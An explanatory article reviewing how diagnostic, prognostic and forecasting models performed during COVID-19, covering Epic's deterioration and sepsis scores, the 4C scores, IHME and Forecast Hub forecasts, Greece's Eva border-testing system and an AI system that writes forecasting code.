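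The Oxford trial had finished when the article appeared, but its results came out in March 2022. They are an exception to the headline's "none" if a faster result for a few hundred patients counts as help. The headline concerns tools for detecting the disease, so the discovery of baricitinib does not contradict it, and the models that predicted how ill a patient would become should be judged separately. The evidence in mid-2021 justified saying that, despite hundreds of studies, no one had shown a diagnostic model to improve patients' health, and that the published models for reading scans gave little reason to expect it.

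Wynants thought the models were very similar and repeated the same mistakes, and that doctors might have had something useful by then if the models' makers had tested existing ones instead of building new ones. Her explanation fits London and Kimmelman's complaint about drug trials. The two tools with the most informative tests came from teams in Minnesota and Oxford that had each kept returning to one model. The hospitals learned from testing how little they should rely on the Minnesota model.

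### What later reviews add

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the early criticism. Caliman-Sturdza (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, finds that most of the initial research reported high internal accuracy but was biased, had little external validation and applied poorly to real hospitals. She also covers newer systems that combine scans with clinical data, and still lists external validation and effects on patients as priorities for future work. *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* (2025) describes the early accuracies of 95–100% as probably wrong, because developers had used test images in training. But it also lists a study with 100% accuracy among its highlights without repeating that warning.

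New X-ray studies are more careful, but they still use many of the same images. For *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026), researchers screened about 10,000 images from four public collections and removed duplicates, children's scans and side views. Two of the four were the collections that DeGrave and colleagues had combined in 2020 to demonstrate shortcuts, one with no COVID-19 patients and the other with images from publications and websites. Some of the collections did not identify the patients, so the researchers warn that X-rays of the same person may be in both the training and validation data.

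## Whether the triage and risk scores worked

Laboratory tests became widely available after the summer of 2020, so hospitals had less need for software that diagnosed COVID-19. They still had to judge which patients would get worse. Wynants and colleagues therefore left diagnostic models out of the final update of their review, finished in July 2022, and assessed 606 prognostic models and validations published by February 2021. They rated 545 of these (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

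As with the scan readers, a weak study did not always mean a bad model. The study that developed Xie's model, which predicts death in hospital, did not get a low-risk rating, yet the model did adequately when other researchers tested it properly. But for 262 of the 381 new models, the developers did not publish the equation, so outsiders could not rebuild the model and check it.

### How weak studies produced high scores

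The most common fault was too small a sample, which affected 67% of the models and validations. A typical development study had 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome. With so few cases, a model easily learns coincidences, a problem called overfitting. If developers test 75 characteristics unrelated to the outcome and keep any that pass the usual 5% significance test, about four will pass by chance. Including those four makes the model look more accurate on the original patients than it is, and its predictions for other patients get worse. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* cites a model with 75 predictors, built and validated on 133 patients, that had an AUROC of 0.95.

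Poor evaluation then hid the problem. Of the 606 entries, 96 had no internal or external validation. Other developers validated their models internally without repeating every modelling step. For instance, if they had already used all the patients to choose the predictors, the test patients were no longer new to the model.

Some studies also excluded patients who were still in hospital when data collection ended. If 10 of 100 admitted patients have died, 40 have gone home and 50 are still in hospital, excluding those 50 gives a death rate of 20%. If five of the 50 die later, the true rate is 15%, and a model trained on the reduced sample will overstate the risk. Most readers could not have spotted such an error, because researchers showed calibration plots for only 26% of the models for diagnosed patients.

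Even external validations were mostly too small, with a median of 299 patients and 42 outcomes. At that size, a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 could plausibly score from about 0.72 to 0.88.

In the studies at low risk of bias, the C index was 0.77–0.93 for newly developed models and 0.56–0.78 in external validations. The two ranges cover largely different models, so the gap between them does not show how much any one model's performance fell. All 22 of the low-risk validations also came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre. *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model for adults hospitalised* (Gupta, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the 22 models in that study was more useful than age alone for predicting death, or than oxygen saturation alone, which a finger clip can measure, for predicting deterioration.

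### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic developed its index on more than 130,000 hospital stays at three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016. The score is meant to reflect the risk that, in the next 12 to 38 hours, a patient will die or need resuscitation, intensive care or an emergency visit from a rapid response team. It uses routine measurements and nurses' assessments, such as how conscious the patient is. Epic did not publish how the model weighs its inputs. No peer-reviewed study had tested the score on patients of any kind when hospitals began relying on it for COVID-19 patients.

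The University of Michigan ran the first independent test. Its hospital had calculated the scores since late 2018 without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not have influenced treatment. The researchers looked at 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients between 9 March and 20 May 2020, leaving out patients who went straight to intensive care. In 103 of these stays, the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died.

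The index ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but no cut-off kept both false alarms and missed cases low. The researchers chose a high-risk cut-off of 68.8. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Highest score during the stay | Stays | Patient deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| 68.8 or more | About 54 | About 40 (74%) |
| Below 68.8 | About 338 | About 63 (19%) |

Clinicians could safely treat a score above the cut-off as a reason to see the patient immediately. The median warning time was 24 hours, but it was less than an hour and a half for a quarter of the correctly flagged patients. A lower score gave little reassurance, because most patients who deteriorated never reached the cut-off.

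The researchers also looked for patients who might safely move to a field hospital. Of the 286 patients who were still on the wards after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated, 19% later did. The rate was about half that, 10%, among those whose score had never exceeded 37.9. This group was small, but the paper gives its size as both 14 patients and 13%, which would be about 37. Karandeep Singh, who led the study and chaired the hospital's clinical intelligence committee, told Reuter, "Is that enough to make a decision on? We didn't think so."

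Users could also easily mistake a score of 70 for a 70% risk and overestimate the danger. The score fluctuated from one 15-minute interval to the next because it used only the latest value of each measurement. The researchers recommended checking whether a patient had ever crossed a cut-off and paying less attention to the current score.

Later studies mostly agree about how well the index ranks patients by risk. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, from March 2026, combined seven studies with 542,983 hospital stays and found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own figures. But results varied greatly between studies, and at the cut-offs listed, the index flagged only 24–50% of the patients who deteriorated. The review gives the Michigan study's specificity as 80%, which is probably a mistake, since the counts above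 imply about 95%.

Hospitals now have at least one alternative that they can inspect, a deterioration model with public code. The University of Michigan, which developed the model, announced in *Open-source patient model tops industry standard* that it outperformed Epic's index by more than 21% at 12 other hospital centres.

### Sepsis alerts when the patients changed

Epic also sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Karandeep Singh explains in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the model's score is the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. COVID-19 tested how such a model performs when the patients it scores suddenly change.

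Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, lined up the records of 24 hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert when a score reached 6, at most once a day per patient.

| Week beginning, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
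| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share in the last column rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts a day among 6,634 people would have raised the share to about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients, or from remaining patients who set off more alerts than before.

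It is less clear whether those alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), call them spurious and give them as an extreme case of dataset shift. They say COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so fever was no longer the same warning sign that the model had learned to use. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, although Karandeep Singh co-wrote both papers. They did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Some of the extra alerts may have correctly identified very sick people. But hospitals had designed their response to an alert mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong care.

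Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that there were too many alerts, and the university switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues describe no other shutdown. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make such complaints easy and to have a committee that can act on them. They also recommend tracking each model's accuracy and calibration, and running a model silently before using it in a new setting.

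The sepsis model had other weaknesses that persisted after the first wave. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the original version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window at two county emergency departments in 2023, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (February 2026) reports that the new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems but still produced many false alarms.

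Those AUROCs may also overstate how well the new version works, depending on how the researchers calculated them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated its AUROC in two ways for 31,951 hospital stays. When they used only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, it was 0.86. When they judged every score separately, it was 0.62, and 4% of alarms were correct. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences when responding to scores on a screen.

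Whether researchers judge single scores or whole hospital stays does not always change the result much, or in the same direction. The Michigan researchers got similar AUROCs for the deterioration index with both methods. Byrd and colleagues found the index acceptable when they judged single scores and poor when they judged whole hospital stays.

### The 4C scores

The British research consortium ISARIC4C, which had far more data than most developers, produced two scores for adults in hospital with COVID-19. *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* (Knight, Ho and colleagues, 2020) introduced the 4C Mortality Score, which predicts death in hospital. The score runs from 0 to 21 points and uses eight items, which *External Validation of the 4C (Coronavirus Clinical Characterization Consortium) Mortality Score* lists as age, sex, other illnesses, breathing rate, oxygen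 saturation, level of consciousness and two blood tests.

The 4C Deterioration model, which Gupta and colleagues developed, predicts whether a patient will die, need help with breathing or enter intensive or high-dependency care. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and records of 74,944 adults from 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. They tested it in stages:

1. They set aside all the patients from London.
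2. They divided the others into eight regions, trained the model on seven and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until every region had been the test region.
3. They trained the final model on all eight regions and tested it on the 8,239 London patients.

The new model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. It was 0.77 in London, where the predicted risks closely matched what happened. NEWS2, a general early warning score, had an AUROC of 0.69 on the same patients. The models differed more in calibration. The calibration slope is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate. The new model's slope was 0.96. An older model, DL-Poor, had a slope of 0.13, which means its high predictions were much too high and its low ones much too low.

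Both scores also continued to perform well over time. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* tested them on 76,588 patients admitted to 306 hospitals during Britain's second wave. The AUROC was 0.78 for the mortality score and 0.76 for the deterioration model, and neither needed recalibrating. Recruitment ended in February 2021, early in the vaccination campaign, so this result does not cover most vaccinated patients or the later variants.

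These figures are lower than the median C index of 0.81 that Wynants and colleagues found among models for diagnosed patients, but most of those models came from studies at high risk of bias. An AUROC of 0.76 to 0.78 is probably close to the best possible with routine measurements at admission. A hospital that compared only the published figures would have rejected two of the best-tested scores.

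The deterioration model underestimated the risk for patients who had caught COVID-19 in hospital. More than a third of patients had no recorded chest X-ray result, one of the model's 11 predictors, so the researchers estimated the missing values statistically. Gupta and colleagues published the full equation so that others could test it abroad. The two large studies measured how accurate the scores were, but did not test whether patients did better when doctors used them.

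### NYU Langone's search for patients who could go home

NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, began by asking which prediction would change what doctors did. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) explains that discharging patients sooner would free beds without requiring more staff. The developers rejected more obvious choices. Faster testing had made a diagnostic model unnecessary. Predicting who would later need intensive care would not have changed much, because intensive care beds were already going only to patients who needed one immediately.

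The team therefore predicted which patients would get through the next 96 hours without dying, entering intensive care, needing a lot of oxygen or returning to hospital after discharge. They trained several models on patients from four hospitals, starting with 65 variables. A complex model was slightly more accurate, but they chose a simple one that used 13 measurements and had an AUROC of about 0.95.

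That figure owed a lot to easy cases. Needing a lot of oxygen counted as a bad outcome, so patients who were already on it were easy to classify. Among the rest, the AUROC was 0.78. The model's colour codes were more informative for a doctor:

| Colour | Predictions followed by 96 hours without a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Green | 90.0% |
| Orange | 67.3% |
| Red | 7.9% |

Before clinicians saw the scores, doctors and medical students reviewed 30 patients with a green score and judged 23 of the scores clinically valid. Most of the other seven patients had a separate problem, such as an untreated dental abscess. The scores went live on 15 May 2020. Over the next ten days, 93.3% of green predictions were correct, but the model found only 41% of favourable outcomes.

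NYU Langone then ran a randomised trial, which was very unusual for a COVID-19 model. The trial tested whether displaying the scores at the four hospitals would shorten patients' stays (Major, 2022). According to NYU Langone's *COVID-19 Predictive Model*, showing the scores was safe but did not shorten stays.

One likely reason is that, for the 23 valid green scores, the patient's own team had already recognised the low risk or was starting to consider discharge. The model was sometimes a day or two ahead of the team, but a patient may have to stay in hospital for reasons other than COVID-19. The trial also began after New York's first surge, when hospitals had less need to free beds. The result might have been different in March, but there is no evidence for this.

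The model was also unsuitable for newly admitted patients. Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs, one of the developers, told HealthITAnalytics (*Predicting COVID-19 Outcomes with Artificial Intelligence, EHR Data*) that it was meant for people who were past the worst of their illness. A patient without a green score was not necessarily about to deteriorate.

Another model identified low-risk patients well when they first came to hospital. *A 12-hospital prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support prognostic algorithm* covers 2,174 patients, about 61% of whom tested positive. None of the patients with the lowest fifth of scores died, entered intensive care or needed a ventilator. In the highest fifth, 22% died. Many of these patients were less ill than those in the Michigan study, so the results are not directly comparable.

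### QCovid and the shielding list

QCovid estimated the risk for people who had not caught the virus, so that the most vulnerable could take precautions. In February 2021, England used it to extend the list of people advised to shield, which meant staying at home and avoiding contact with others.

It consists of four models, which predict hospital admission and death separately for men and women from age, ethnic group, local deprivation, body mass index and a range of illnesses. Wynants and colleagues rated all four at low risk of bias, which was rare among models for the general population. Eight of the 13 such models they reviewed used only substitutes for COVID-19 outcomes, such as earlier admissions for influenza or pneumonia.

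In external validation, QCovid underestimated the risk for high-risk people, the group that a shielding list is supposed to find. The researchers corrected this by recalibrating the model. But the right calibration changes with the epidemic, because a person's risk of dying from COVID-19 depends on the chance of catching it. For example, if someone has a 10% chance of dying if infected, their risk of dying from COVID-19 over the next three months is 0.5% when 5% of similar people catch the virus in that time, and 0.1% when 1% do.

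QCovid's ranking of people by risk may hardly change even as its risk estimates become outdated. Unless someone keeps updating it, QCovid is therefore safer for choosing the 1% of people at highest risk than for choosing everyone whose risk exceeds a fixed percentage. Vaccination and new variants also change the risk, by different amounts for different people. Wynants and colleagues consider miscalibration a particular concern for this type of model.

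Even an accurate risk prediction doesn't show that shielding helped. Staying at home for months is a heavy burden, and some people on the list would not have caught the virus anyway. Researchers could estimate the benefit by comparing people just above the cut-off with similar people just below it.

### Monitoring patients and rationing care

In most documented cases, hospitals used these scores to decide who got extra attention. At Michigan Medicine, rapid response teams used Epic's index to help decide which patients to check on. After thousands of positive tests overwhelmed the Cleveland Clinic's programme for infected people at home, the clinic used a model to choose which of them its nurses should call every day. Other hospitals used scores to decide whom to contact first about antibody treatment. These uses rationed staff time and medicines, but patients with low scores could still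 call a doctor or come to hospital.

Little has been reported about models deciding who got a ventilator. Reuter describes no hospital that used one this way. In the nearest case, Michigan Medicine planned to use the Epic index to choose patients for its field hospital but never had to. Stanford used 159 patients to test its model for predicting ventilator use, then shelved it as cases fell. Written triage plans more often relied on organ-failure scores, which are simple point systems with their own racial bias. Some hospitals may still have used models to allocate ventilators, because most of those Reuter contacted did not answer and hospitals also used unpublished models.

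Reuter's clearest example of a formula that misallocated something scarce is the set of rules Stanford used, without machine learning, to decide which staff should get the first vaccines. The rules favoured administrators and doctors who were seeing patients remotely, and left out most of its 1,300 resident doctors, who had been working on the front line. The university blamed a "complex algorithm" for the result.

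The 4C data show why even a well-tested deterioration model would be a poor guide to who should get intensive care. Gupta and colleagues counted extra breathing support, admission to intensive care and death as deterioration. The median age was 83 among patients whose first recorded deterioration was death, and 65 among those who first had one of the other two. The researchers suggest that doctors' decisions about whom to treat more intensively may partly explain the difference. If so, a model that predicts admission to intensive care has partly learned whom doctors chose to admit in 2020, and a hospital that used it to allocate beds would repeat those choices.

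## Whether machine learning forecast the epidemic and directed testing

Software raised one of the first alarms about COVID-19. At 11:12 p.m. on 30 December 2019, HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans online news and social media for signs of outbreaks, sent an alert about unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan. The Associated Press's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?* calls it the first public alert outside China. The alert was a one-line email reporting seven people in critical condition, with an urgency rating of three out of five, according to the Pulitzer Center. HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise the alert's importance.

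About half an hour after HealthMap's alert, Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist in New York, sent a more detailed notice to the 85,000 subscribers of ProMED, a volunteer-led mailing list on emerging diseases. She had started work on it four hours before HealthMap's alert because the reports reminded her of SARS, the coronavirus outbreak of 2003.

BlueDot, the Canadian company that later won a government contract, detected the outbreak nearly 11 hours after HealthMap. At about 10 a.m. Toronto time on 31 December, its system found a Chinese article about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, according to CTV News' *How a Canadian company spotted the coronavirus outbreak before health officials*. The software scans 100,000 news articles a day in 65 languages, and doctors, vets and epidemiologists review what it finds, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T infectious disease expert's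 AI firm*. BlueDot's staff rushed to verify the report and alerted clients that day. The National's *Coronavirus* lists health workers in Canada and the United States and some airlines among the recipients.

BlueDot beat only the health authorities' public warnings, by about a week. WHO also learned of the cluster on 31 December, partly from a media report on ProMED, according to Medical Xpress' *Ten key moments in WHO's COVID-19 response* (2021). All these systems depended on people in Wuhan having already noticed the cluster and written about it.

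A lead of a few hours made little difference, because WHO took another month to declare an emergency. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports that an independent panel blamed an outdated alert system and WHO's lack of resources and authority. The alerts also did not establish how serious the illness was. Clark Freifeld, who works on HealthMap, told Rappler that it is hard to tell whether an unidentified respiratory illness is serious. BlueDot's founder, Kamran Khan, told CBS News in *The computer algorithm that was among the first to detect the coronavirus* that he had not known the outbreak would become a pandemic.

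BlueDot's work on where the virus would go next may have been its more useful contribution. In early January, Khan and Isaac Bogoch, a doctor in Toronto, used flight data to find the cities outside mainland China with the closest links to Wuhan. The busiest routes went to Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong, where cases appeared a few days later.

Earlier automatic surveillance systems also had trouble separating signal from noise. Google Flu Trends estimated the amount of flu in the United States from people's searches. It worked well at first but overestimated flu from 2011 to 2013, largely because nobody retrained it as search habits changed and because it counted searches for flu news as signs of infection. Newer systems combine searches with official data. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes one that ran live across the United States in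 the 2024–25 season and detected 98% of outbreak onsets. This is a strong result, but a health department would also need to know how often the system raised false alarms. The outbreaks were of flu, similar illnesses and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus), which return every year, so the system had past seasons to learn from.

### Three kinds of forecast

Once COVID-19 was spreading, officials wanted to know how many people would fall ill or die in the coming weeks. Forecasters used three broad methods, and many teams combined them.

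A *mechanistic* model, such as the one inside CPAS, represents how people infect each other. In a simple version, a population of *N* has *S* susceptible people and *I* infectious people. Each day there are β*SI*/*N* new infections, where β depends on how much contact people have, and γ*I* people stop being infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so the number of infectious people grows at a rate of about β − γ. If β is 0.25 and γ is 0.10, the number doubles every 4.6 days. If a lockdown then cuts contact by 70%, β falls to 0.075 and the number halves about every 28 days. β is the model's weak point because the forecaster has to guess how people will behave.

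In *curve fitting*, the forecaster picks a shape, such as a bell curve, and adjusts its height, width and peak date until it matches the deaths so far. The method does not model infection and needs very little data, but its forecast is accurate only if deaths keep following the chosen shape.

*Machine learning* uses patterns in past data to predict what will happen next. For example, a model might learn how deaths in a state depend on cases three weeks earlier. It doesn't need a theory of infection or a fixed curve, but it needs many past examples, and in March 2020 there were hardly any. Every new lockdown or variant then caused dataset shift, meaning that new data differed from the data the model had learned from.

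### The IHME forecasts

The best-known American forecasts in the spring of 2020 came from curve fitting. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published its first on 26 March. It predicted about 81,000 American deaths over four months, with a 95% interval of roughly 38,000 to 162,000, and estimated each state's peak date and the number of hospital beds it would need.

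IHME fitted a bell-shaped curve to each state's daily deaths. Few states were near their peak, so it relied on places that had passed theirs, at first only Wuhan, and adjusted for the distancing measures each state had adopted. A bell curve falls as fast as it rises. In the mechanistic example above, infections double in less than five days but take four weeks to halve, so a bell curve fitted to the rise would predict the end of the epidemic far too soon. A bell curve also cannot represent a long plateau or a second wave.

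On 8 April, IHME lowered its forecast to about 60,000 deaths by early August, with an interval of about 31,000 to 127,000. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April. In early May, IHME added a mechanistic model and raised the forecast to about 135,000. By early August, around 155,000 deaths had been reported.

On 31 March, White House officials presented an estimate of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths, and Deborah Birx, who coordinated the coronavirus task force, cited IHME's work when explaining it. On 9 April, Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, said that the toll looked more like 60,000. Particular decisions are difficult to trace to IHME's model. It appealed to governors and hospitals because they needed a forecast for their own state, and IHME offered one on a free website.

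IHME's intervals were worse than its central estimates. *Learning as we go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the early forecasts with the deaths each state reported the next day. The reported number fell outside the 95% interval up to 70% of the time, when it should have been 5%. The intervals in later versions contained the reported number more often, but apparently because IHME had widened them, which made them less useful for planning.

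### How to score a forecast

A forecaster can always catch the outcome by giving a huge range, so a fair score has to reward both narrow intervals and correct ones. The *interval score* does this by adding a penalty for a miss to the interval's width:

score = width + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

Here α is the share of outcomes the interval is supposed to miss. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance adds 10 points to the score. A lower score is better. Suppose two forecasters give 80% intervals for next week's deaths.

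| Deaths that week | Interval 100–200 | Interval 50–300 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 250 |
| 250 | 100 + 10 × 50 = 600 | 250 |

The confident forecaster scores better if right and much worse if wrong. Over many forecasts, the best strategy is to report honestly. Raising the top of an 80% interval by one death always adds one point for width, and saves 10 points whenever the outcome lies above it. The change is therefore worthwhile as long as the forecaster thinks such an outcome has more than a 10% chance. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance of an outcome beyond each end, as an 80% interval should.

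For IHME's 95% intervals, α is 0.05, so each death by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 points to the score. The outcome was around 155,000 deaths, just inside the March interval, which therefore gets no penalty and scores about 124,000. The April interval was narrower but missed by about 28,000 deaths. It scores about 1.2 million, roughly ten times worse, even though the forecast used two more weeks of data.

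The *weighted interval score* (WIS) averages the scores of several intervals, from narrow to wide, and the error of the central estimate. It has become the usual measure for comparing epidemic forecasts.

### The Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub made such comparisons possible. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020. Teams submitted their forecasts before the outcome was known, and the Hub combined them each week into an *ensemble* forecast. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

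*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. One was a baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal last week's, with an uncertainty range based on past changes. Nine of the other 27 models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from multiple models, had 39% less error than the baseline.

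The table shows some of the scores. An error of 1 equals the baseline's, and a well-calibrated model would have 95% in the last column.

| Model | Method | Relative error (WIS) | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combination of the submitted models | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Mechanistic | 0.63 | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Deep learning | 0.75 | 84% |
| IHME-SEIR | IHME's later model, partly mechanistic | 0.79 | 59% |
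| Baseline | Same as last week | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Mechanistic, fitted with machine learning | 1.37 | 31% |

IHME's later model was clearly better than the baseline, but its prediction intervals were still much too narrow. Machine learning gave no consistent advantage. The best models included both mechanistic models and models that mostly extrapolated trends, and adding data such as people's movements did not guarantee accuracy. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* similarly finds that no type of flu model consistently beat the others, and that the CDC's ensemble ranked near the top.

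The ensemble gave the best forecast for a given state and week less often than any other model. But it was in the top half more than 75% of the time, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. This reliability is more useful to a health department than an occasional excellent forecast, because the department can't know which model will be right next week.

Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had about three to four times as much error at that range as at one week. But the error of the baseline, a simple guess, grew faster than that of the good models, so the forecasts were more useful relative to the baseline at four weeks than at one. The best model's average error was 30% lower than the baseline's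 at one week (24.9 against 35.8) and 43% lower at four weeks (39.9 against 70.1).

The death forecasts were weakest during waves, when officials needed them most. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. The ensemble's four-week forecasts were worst in early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of the 26 other models were more accurate. But Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on such moments, since a model that predicted a dramatic change every week would look good at the turning points and be wrong the rest of the time.

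Many of the evaluation's co-authors had built the models it scored, although the forecasts were public and fixed in advance. The evaluation also covers only deaths, which are probably easier to predict than cases or hospital admissions because they come some weeks after both.

### Did forecasting fail?

John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that epidemic forecasts had a poor record even before the pandemic and that COVID-19 made the problem more visible. They blamed bad data, wrong assumptions, results that changed greatly with small changes to the inputs, secrecy about methods, and groupthink. Leaders had trusted models that predicted overwhelmed hospitals, and many wards then stood largely empty. Ioannidis and colleagues expected forecasting to continue, but wanted forecasters to give full ranges of outcomes and keep checking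 their models against results. They also wanted officials who used forecasts to justify a lockdown to weigh its harms to health, the economy and society.

A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a model predicts 100,000 deaths, people stay at home in response and 50,000 die, the prediction was wrong but may have been useful. This is a fair defence of projections of what would happen if nobody acted, but a weak one for IHME's forecasts, which already assumed distancing and turned out too low. It can also excuse almost any error unless forecasters state their assumptions clearly enough for others to check whether they held.

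In *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2020), Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argued that the size of pandemics is *fat-tailed*, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the total harm. A single predicted number therefore has little meaning, and its failure is weak evidence about the risk. A government can have good reason to act early against a new virus without an accurate forecast, much as people insure a house without predicting a fire. Ioannidis and colleagues also reject single-number forecasts. But Taleb and colleagues see uncertainty as a reason for precaution, while Ioannidis and colleagues point out that the precautions may also do great harm.

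The Hub's later results answer part of the charge. They show that forecasters who published their predictions in advance could beat a simple guess up to four weeks ahead. The models also lost more points for predicting too few deaths than too many, which doesn't support the idea that forecasters generally exaggerated. But decisions about lockdowns in March 2020 relied on projections for several months, made with far less data, and nothing in the Hub's record suggests that anyone could have made those accurately. Ioannidis and colleagues were therefore largely right about long-range forecasts, though their criticism of short-range ones was too sweeping.

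### Eva and the Greek border

Greece used machine learning for a more limited problem, which was deciding whom to test when it reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 and could test only a fraction of them. A system called Eva made this choice at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. Eva used reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own decisions. Its developers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021), describe it in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*.

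Eva worked in a daily cycle:

1. Travellers filled in a form before arrival, giving details such as their age, sex and where they were coming from.
2. The system grouped them into types and estimated each type's infection rate from recent test results.
3. It divided the available tests among the types, within the limits of what staff at each entry point could carry out.
4. Laboratories returned the results within about two days, and the system updated its estimates.

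The third step is the difficult one. Testing the types of traveller with the highest known infection rates, called *exploiting*, finds the most cases today. But if the system never tests other travellers, it won't detect a rise in infections among them. Testing to learn more is called *exploring*.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 recent travellers of type A tested positive, and one of 100 of type B. The estimated rates are 2% and 1%, so a system that only exploited its current estimates would test type A. But the true rate could plausibly be from almost zero to about 5% for type B, and from about 1% to 3% for type A. Type B might be the riskier group, and a few more tests would help to show whether it is.

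Eva handled this with a version of the *Gittins index*, which scores each type by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its estimated infection rate. In principle, the index is the infection rate at which testing a type whose rate is known would be as worthwhile as continuing to test the uncertain one. The bonus shrinks as results come in and reduce the uncertainty. Eva also accounted for tests with pending results, because otherwise it might have sent too many tests to the same uncertain type while waiting.

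Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the height of the tourist season. Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that chose travellers by their country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests. These official figures poorly predicted how many travellers without symptoms were infected. Greece also used Eva's estimates to decide which countries' travellers had to show a negative test before arriving.

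This is some of the best evidence that machine learning helped in the pandemic, since the system ran at national scale and its output directly determined what officials did. But the comparison with random testing is an estimate, because Greece did not run the two side by side and the developers had to model what random testing would have found. They also did not show how many infections in Greece the extra detections prevented. Eva had advantages over the epidemic forecasters. It had to predict only a day or two ahead, it received thousands of new results every week, and it could choose where to collect more data.

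### Forecasting models written by AI

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that automatically writes forecasting models, which teams used to write by hand. A language model writes a forecasting program, the system runs it on past data and scores it, and the language model rewrites it to improve the score. For COVID-19, each run produced 2,000 versions of the program.

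ERA faces the same choice as Eva, between building on the best program so far and trying a less promising one that might lead somewhere better. It picks the version with the highest value of

*r* + (1/*n*) × √*V* / (1 + *v*),

where *r* reflects how the version ranks among all *n* versions, *v* counts how often the system has already visited it or its descendants, and *V* is the total of these counts. The second term is the bonus for exploring, and it shrinks each time the system returns to the same version.

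The researchers tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. For each period, it chose a model using the preceding six weeks and forecast up to three weeks beyond the current one. Its average WIS was 26, against 29 for the Hub ensemble. The researchers also had ERA combine pairs of existing methods. Many of the best hybrids paired a simple method, based on historical averages or recent trends, with a more complex one.

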